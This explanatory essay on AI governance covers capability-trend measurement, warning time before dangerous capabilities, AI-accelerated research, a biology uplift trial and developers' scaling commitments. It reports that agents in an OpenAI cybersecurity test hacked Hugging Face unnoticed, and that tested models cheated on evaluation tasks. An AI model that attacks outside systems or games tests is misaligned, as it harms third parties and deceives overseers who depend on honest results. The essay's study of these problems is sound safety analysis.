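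In November, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress was less impressive on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

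This unevenness probably means that D differs between dangers. Hacking resembles the tasks on which models are improving fastest, because an attack either succeeds or fails and a computer can often check the result. A long biological project involves more judgment and slower feedback, so the software trend may overstate how quickly the biological danger is approaching.

### Whether growth has sped up

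Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons were doubling around every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He took this as progress perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps. METR's revision five months later made the recent trend look faster still. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR had found for the period since 2024, so it does not show a further acceleration. The two estimates use different tasks, which could obscure a real acceleration, but the time-horizon data are better evidence of a speedup around 2024 than of another in 2026.

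Part of the earlier speedup may be an artifact of how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were nearly as easy for AI as tasks that take two. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, had a horizon of an hour. Models crossed the easier range during those two years, which would have made their progress look faster than it was.

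Revenue is another way to look at the same question. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does.

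*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that capability, unlike temperature, has no natural scale on which equal steps always represent equal changes. If time horizons were such a scale, going from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks benchmark scores can usually show which model is better, but not by how much. On this view, disputes about whether AI is improving "exponentially" have no clear answer.

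The objection is persuasive, but warning is still possible. If testers detect a precursor in March and the danger arrives in December, they had nine months' warning on any scale that puts the two abilities in the right order. Predicting the December date in March is harder, because it requires a measure regular enough to extrapolate and knowledge of where on it the dangerous capability lies. METR's trend is fairly regular, but nobody has established how long a time horizon a model needs before it can, say, evade its developer's control, so k is largely a guess.

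### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out how to solve unfamiliar puzzles by interacting with them. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, in ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

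Two scores eight months apart can't establish a trend break, although this looks like one. A score under 1% gives almost no information about how far a model is from succeeding, which is one of the problems Lewis describes. In the ten-step example, a model at 20% per step and a model at 60% per step both score under 1%, although the second is much closer to finishing. A famous benchmark can also attract a lot of effort, so part of the rise may reflect work aimed at this kind of puzzle. The 30-point difference between Astra's two results shows how much scores depend on the setup.

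The most likely explanation is that models were already improving quickly and crossed a threshold. Models from two companies reached similar scores in the same month, which suggests general progress more than one company's discovery, though both companies may have been optimizing for the benchmark. Scores for the models released in between, broken down by environment or by step, would help show whether this explanation is right. It would be supported if the separate scores climbed steadily, whereas a sudden rise in all of them would suggest a break in the trend.

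ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous capability. But if it had been a safety test with a trigger at 50%, the March results would have seemed to leave a wide safety margin, and the developer would have had at most eight months of warning. A precursor test needs scores that can change while the dangerous capability is still some way off.

Models can also score higher without crossing a practical threshold. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its capabilities index. A developer that treated a high index score as proof of a dangerous capability would sometimes act too early.

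### When AI speeds up AI research

The formula holds only if D stays fixed, which is doubtful if AI does much of the research that produces better AI. Each doubling would then take less time than the one before, even while the developer was using its warning time.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the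 figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

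METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into training the models, was not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks another input deserves more credit, namely the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

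software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

In this model, making software progress 2.5 times faster takes about 5.3 times as much labor if computing power stays the same, but only 2.5 times as much if computing power also grows 2.5 times. After accounting for growth in computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The distinction matters for policy because governments can limit computing power more easily than they can limit how much models help researchers.

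Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a more alarming conclusion and guesses that AI may now be speeding up research labor about tenfold. Training compute accounts for part of overall progress, so doubling the pace of progress would require software to advance perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments contribute equally to software progress, and only labor has sped up, the labor speedup is the square of that, or about four to nine times. Cotra's guess is higher because ideas get harder to find. It is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report informally. Tadepalli's objection affects the calculation, because extra computing power would reduce the labor speedup required. Self-reports are also weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day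 and calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

People who accept the twofold figure still disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps producing better AI, less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speedup counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration almost at once, though the shortage could still slow it later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

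Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk gives some idea of how such thresholds work in practice. In May 2026, reviewing the company's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked large accelerations that might come before full automation. In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident that the speedup was below twofold because its models were nearing the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, now for the models of July 15, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

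That judgment came 16 weeks after the date it concerned, or about one doubling at the current pace. Meanwhile, Anthropic had said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" a related threshold, for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company already has. Defenders can point out that the warning came while the risk was still low, as it should. But the warning was hard to detect, and even a specialist team with unusual access could conclude only that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold some months before.

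### Harm before release

Many safety policies schedule their main tests just before a model goes on sale. METR has argued that this timing suits products that endanger mainly their users, whereas a powerful model can do harm as soon as it exists. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals of its own while the company uses it internally. Training is also harder to undo than release, because a model withdrawn from sale can still be stolen as long as the company keeps the weights.

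Developers get less warning if they use a model internally before testing it. If the warning period spans k doublings of D months each, tests are I months apart, and each model is used internally for L months before testing, the shortest warning is kD − I − L months. With three doublings of 3.6 months, tests every six months and two months of internal use, that is 2.8 months.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, showed that danger can arise during testing itself. Thousands of agents took part, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI later invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior during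 one week of the events.

No release decision could have prevented the incident, because the models were still inside the company. The incident was also a warning, and it did fairly little harm compared with what people fear. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Her suggestion that no other warning may follow is a guess, and one incident can't support it on its own. The incident does show that a developer that planned to detect a dangerous capability through evaluations may first learn of it from the damage it causes.

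### Testing earlier and more often

Defenders can answer much of this by proposing earlier and more frequent tests. Developers can test models during training, and METR recommends testing before widespread internal use at the latest. In the table, moving from two tests a year to one a month raises the worst-case warning at the current pace from 4.8 months to 9.8. The time each test takes limits how often developers can test, since one of METR's time-horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks.

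A developer can also time its tests by progress instead of by the calendar. If it tests after every j doublings, the worst-case warning is (k − j)D. As long as j is smaller than k, models can't cross the whole buffer between tests, however fast progress is. The warning still gets shorter in months as D falls, and someone has to measure progress well enough to know when the next test is due.

Setting thresholds early makes k larger but causes more false alarms. At tenfold growth a year, the 20-month standard means acting on models with less than a hundredth of the dangerous level of ability. A company might reasonably refuse to restrict such a model, but it could still start building safeguards at the early threshold and save the restrictions for a later one. This is probably the defenders' best use of a weak precursor, because a false alarm would then waste some engineering time without losing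 the company a product.

None of these changes helps much when the precursor and the danger arrive together, because there is nothing to detect early. A half-trained model may also lack abilities that appear only in the last stages of training. The remaining protection is to treat every new model as possibly dangerous until someone has tested it, with strong security during training and a test environment that can contain a model more capable than expected. This policy costs much more than waiting for a precursor, but it has been much easier to argue for since July.

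### Forecasts registered in advance

Each side could test its view by publishing forecasts and scoring them. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and her forecast looked much too conservative. The November figure of about a working week is near the top of her range, though it comes from a new set of tasks. Greenblatt was surprised in the opposite direction in 2025. He had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

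These forecasts concern general software skill, but evaluation-centered governance needs forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Before training a model, a developer could publish the chance that the model will cross each capability threshold. The developer could also name the precursor it expects to see first and estimate how many months later the dangerous capability will follow. Outsiders would score these forecasts, including in cases where the capability never appeared. A record could be built faster by running the same exercise on harmless abilities, or by having people choose precursors from old models' results without seeing the results of later models.

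If precursors appeared at least a year before the dangerous capability in 20 out of 20 such cases, critics should accept that buffers usually exist. They could fairly add that 20 successes, even in independent and representative cases, are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, which is high for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Defenders should change their minds if a dangerous capability appeared when the previous test had found no precursor, or if safeguards repeatedly took longer to build than the warning period allowed.

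Observing the research feedback loop may answer the question sooner. If Anthropic's rate of progress falls back toward its old level in 2027 while its use of AI keeps rising, the fear that warning time is shrinking rapidly will look exaggerated. If the rate doubles again, testing every six months with a three-doubling buffer will no longer guarantee any warning.

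## Whether measurement can mature in time

Calculations of warning time depend on testers being able to tell how far a model is from a dangerous capability, and at present they often can't. Defenders expect the methods to improve, as methods in young fields usually do. Critics reply that models are improving too, and that a good test is little use if stronger models have already been released by the time it is ready.

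A police breath test is an example of mature measurement. It is valid, meaning that it measures what the law limits, the alcohol in a driver's blood. It is reliable, because a second breath gives nearly the same reading. Its makers know how large the error can be. And because researchers have linked blood alcohol to crash risk, legislators can set a limit and police can enforce it without debating each case.

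A mature capability evaluation would use tasks that resemble the real danger, give different testers the same result, include an accurate margin of error, and link each score to an amount of harm in a way that most informed people accept. Researchers have made some progress on the first three but have barely begun to link scores to harm.

### The grey zone

When models were weak, testers did not need that link. A model that failed basic questions about viruses could not have coached a novice through making one. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial recalls that companies used to rule out risks partly by pointing to biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

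Anthropic (2026) described the consequence in February, when it announced the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and Karnofsky calls it the grey zone.

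A test becomes less informative as more harmless models pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a model could really help a novice make a weapon, and that any such model would pass a certain quiz. If only 5% of harmless models pass, then passing raises the chance of danger to about 90%, and failing lowers it to zero. If 80% of harmless models pass, passing raises the chance only to about 35%, which is too high to ignore but probably too low to persuade a rival company or a legislature to make large sacrifices.

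Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Models were expected to cross it early enough that companies could prevent serious risk, but late enough that a campaign for worldwide action could realistically succeed. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its level-three safeguards, he wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

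When tests show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A rule that requires developers to prove safety would stop the model, while a rule that requires proof of danger would allow it. Critics who want developers to carry the burden therefore don't need better tests to reach their conclusion, but defenders of threshold-based policies do, because people are supposed to use a threshold to decide when to change course.

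### The laboratory trial

Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a large wet-lab trial, in which people work with real cells and chemicals. The company said the results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic didn't name the trial. The closest published match is the 153-person trial that the CSIS primer cites, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had reported six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for it, and the paper's acknowledgments include staff at Anthropic and other AI companies. The match isn't certain, because Karnofsky was still describing a trial's results as forthcoming when Anthropic made its announcement.

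The research group Active Site ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in summer 2025. It recruited people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

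Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of those rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than the planners expected. They had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to the 90% the planners wanted would take about 870 participants, by a standard approximation.

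Other measurements were more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These models probably helped a little, but not enormously.

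This result is useful, but it is limited to models from mid-2025 and novices who had four hours of training in using them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a chatbot, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. A determined attacker could have more than eight weeks to learn, but would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

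The paper came out nearly eight months after the first session. If biological ability had doubled every 3.6 months, as in METR's current software trend, it would have increased by a factor of about four and a half in that time. It probably grew more slowly, but nobody has a comparable measure of its growth.

### On a screen and at the bench

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review of the evidence, discusses this trial alongside *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which had a very different result. The review reports that in the second study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The study used two small groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47,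 who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, typically one each.

Both results can be right, since the two kinds of work take different skills. Deciding which test better represents an attack is harder. For a lone novice, the laboratory trial seems more valid, because producing a virus takes hands-on skill that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. But the on-screen results may be more informative about a group that already has a skilled technician and lacks a planner.

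More participants in either study would narrow its margin of error but wouldn't settle this question. Settling it would require evidence about who the attackers are likely to be and which part of the work they usually fail at.

### How uncertain a time horizon is

Measurements can be imprecise even in software, which should be easier to measure than biology. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower end, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. A developer relying on a safety buffer of three doublings couldn't tell from this measurement how much of the buffer remained.

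The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could already do many of the hardest tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and by Cotra's count the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The estimate was then about 14.5 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved it to eight or 20. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

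The statistics add uncertainty of their own. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a candid review of its own method, METR (2026) shows that this curve can behave strangely. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, and the formula can accommodate those failures only by making the whole curve flatter, which stretches it further toward long tasks. When the analyst replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The imaginary model was better than the real one, but its score was lower.

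The review also tried other reasonable choices:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Correct a fitting mistake (made in March 2026) | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Allow for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
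| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |

These reductions overlap, so adding them up would double-count. They also don't prove that the published estimates are too high. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the times of people who succeed, so a task that many others gave up on looks easier than it is. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

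The growth rate is much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same. Forecasters can therefore trust METR's trend more than a company can trust a threshold set at, say, 40 hours.

Neither analysis shows that a time horizon measures the right thing. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that help check this. METR itself reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Real software has to satisfy the person who asked for it, so automatic scores probably overstate how useful the models are.

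### Harder tests cost time

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is a typical case. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

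The obvious remedy is to write harder tests. For time horizons, that means finding people to do longer tasks. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and three attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $1.2 million. AI companies can easily afford this, but they may have trouble finding experienced programmers who are free for a month. Lee suspects many would have to quit their jobs.

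Even if METR extended its reliable range from 16 hours to 160, models whose horizons grow tenfold a year would outgrow the new range in about 12 months. The next tenfold extension would need tasks that take a person most of a working year. METR had already fallen behind by the middle of 2026, when its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. It has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

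### Cheating and incomplete reports

Cheating, which all five models in AISI's July 2026 report attempted, also makes a test score harder to interpret. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 40, and cheats on the other 20. Its score is 60% if the testers count the cheating as success, 40% if they count it as failure, and 50% if they exclude those tasks. None of these is clearly right, because nobody knows how many of the 20 tasks the model would have completed without cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in its runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones, all of which takes time. Evaluation awareness can also distort a score, even when the model breaks no rules.

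Readers can allow for such problems only if testers describe what they did. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to explain which threat a test represents, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on the same task, and how the results led to their conclusion. Developers often leave some of this out.

A report can also disclose its limits and then draw too strong a conclusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial that tested whether its model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. It says that the trial involved no laboratory work and covered one pathogen, and that the results might not apply to other threats. Then it cites the small sample and a significant outlier as reasons to conclude that "neither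 model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But a small sample with an outlier is a reason to call the trial inconclusive. And a comparison between the two models might have shown no difference even if both had helped a great deal.

Outsiders sometimes can't judge the reasoning at all. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. Having more people try to interpret this kind of evidence would help.

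### Why defenders expect improvement

Much of this criticism comes from people who build or use the tests. METR found a mistake in its own analysis, published a correction and then looked for more mistakes. ErnestScribbler could check the results because METR had released data. Defenders can argue that young sciences usually improve this way, and that three years is not long for a field that had to invent most of its methods.

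They can also say that the laboratory trial made the next one easier. Researchers now know roughly how novices do without AI, which used to be a major point of disagreement. They also know that completing every task is too rare to be a good measure, and that counting steps is more informative. According to METR's post on the trial, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model with the same participants is fairly cheap. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that companies use in between. It also suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out.

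The post acknowledges that this plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release and a few months of higher risk are tolerable. The first condition rules out models with published weights.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their original forecasts of the trial's results had been too high, at 27% completion with AI and 12% without. Forecasters also thought that a fivefold increase in success with AI in a repeat of the trial would go along with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. These forecasts start to supply the missing link between a score and harm, but they are still opinions, and part of the convergence may come from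 people copying one another.

Some newer methods avoid the most expensive steps. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, who randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Testers didn't have to spend a month on a baseline, and they could compare each new model with the last one in the same way. But the pilot covered only one task, of a kind Opus 4.6 was already good at, and making a program faster is very different from causing a catastrophe.

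Standards are developing too. STREAM gives developers a common list of things to report, and OpenAI has published guidance on third-party evaluation. Common reporting rules would make results easier to compare, but they wouldn't fix a test that doesn't measure what it is meant to measure.

The race between testing and AI capabilities depends most on whether AI can help build the tests, because tests would then improve faster as models did. The evidence so far is mixed. AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which one person published nine days after METR's November update. But models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations. Newsroom America notes that companies have improved models most in areas where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can check automatically whether a new evaluation measures the right thing. Models may therefore speed up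 the analysis of tests well before they can design good ones. Testers would also need a way to make sure that a test built by a model didn't have a gap that worked in the model's favor.

### When a rough measurement is enough

Defenders reply that evaluations can guide decisions even without these improvements, because people often act on rough measurements. Someone who smells gas, for example, opens a window without waiting for a reading in parts per million. If a test can't show that a model is safe, the developer can take precautions.

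The reply is right about some precautions and wrong about others. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, a set of filters costs $10 million, and halting a model costs $5 billion. If each measure would completely prevent the disaster, the filters are worth buying when the chance of disaster is above 0.01%, and the halt is worth it when the chance is above 5%. If the best available tests put the chance somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, the filters are worth buying anywhere in that range, so better measurement wouldn't change the decision. But the decision to halt depends on whether the chance is above 5%, which the tests can't establish.

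Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. The company said that the level-three safeguards it adopted as a precaution had come at reasonable cost. It doubted that it could meet the requirements for higher levels on its own, and in February it dropped its commitment to pause if it failed to meet them. Karnofsky feared that slowing down alone in the grey zone would look like raising a false alarm.

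A cautious rule also produces false alarms, which people have to tolerate. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a cautious test flags it along with nine harmless ones. Nine out of ten alarms are then false. Biologists might accept this if an alarm means that a chatbot refuses some of their questions. But if an alarm means a six-month halt, investors and customers will probably demand a weaker rule long before the test flags a dangerous model.

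The company's break-even point may also differ from the public's. If the company expected to bear only 1% of the cost of the disaster, it would find the filters worth buying only when the chance of disaster was above 1%, and the halt would never be worth its cost. A regulator could correct this by making the company bear more of the harm or by ordering the precaution. But the regulator would also have to defend its false alarms, which would be difficult with rough measurements. Rough measurement is therefore enough to justify cheap safeguards, but it can justify expensive ones only where someone with authority has decided in advance to accept being wrong most of the time.

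### Two teams, one model

The most useful demonstration of mature measurement would be for two teams, working independently, to assess the same model before its release and reach the same judgment of its risk. They should choose their own tasks and their own methods of eliciting the model's capabilities, since two teams using the same flawed test would agree for the wrong reason. Each should publish a probability of serious harm with a margin of error, and the decision it recommends.

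A test of whether evaluation teams agree should concentrate on borderline models, because agreement on easy cases wouldn't show much. If each team rates nine models in ten as low-risk whatever it finds, any two will agree 82% of the time by chance. If the teams recommended the same decision on nine out of ten borderline models, and later laboratory trials mostly supported those decisions, critics would have to admit that governance could rely more on the tests. If the teams split about evenly, defenders should stop presenting thresholds as a reliable trigger for costly action.

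Critics should also become more optimistic if the next large biology trial reports a narrow range of estimates before the successors of the models it tested are available. Defenders should become less optimistic if, despite what researchers learned from the first trial, the next one still can't distinguish no help from a doubling. METR's new suite provides a quicker check. If leading models become too capable for it to measure by the end of 2027 and METR has no replacement ready, capabilities will be advancing faster than measurement even in the domain that is easiest to measure.

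## How far developers and outside evaluators can be trusted

Even a perfect test depends on whoever runs it and reports the result, which for frontier models is usually the company that hopes to sell the model. It is more useful to ask separately whether a developer tests well, whether it reports fully, and whether it keeps its own rules when they conflict with its interests. People often merge these into a single question about whether the company is trustworthy.

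Careless testing, selective reporting and broken promises need different remedies. If a company tests carelessly but publishes its methods, outsiders can repeat the tests and find the mistakes. If it tests carefully but leaves out the worst result, repeating the published tests won't reveal the omission, so an auditor has to compare the public report with the company's own records. If it tests carefully and publishes everything but then drops a safeguard it had promised, an auditor can point this out but can't stop it. Stopping it takes a law or some other obligation that the company can't rewrite by itself.

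### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented test of whether a developer keeps its rules, because the company has kept successive versions public. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Twenty months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

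Anthropic's policy always allowed exceptions, and Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, trace how they widened. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's extra contribution to the risk would be small. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments had been conditional in principle.

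Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 instead of using its exit clause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says it made the change because pausing while careless rivals race ahead would be dangerous, but it concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
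| Existing level-three safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Future safeguards | Outlined for two levels ahead | Outlined for the next level only |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with such a case only recommended |
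| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, with an overall judgment of risk |
| Plans | Commitments | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but nonbinding goals |

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover two situations. In one, it has a model that could dramatically speed up research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is the one in which people would most want to rely on the promises.

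Anthropic kept several procedural rules. A named officer oversees the policy, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but not necessarily to delay anything in the meantime.

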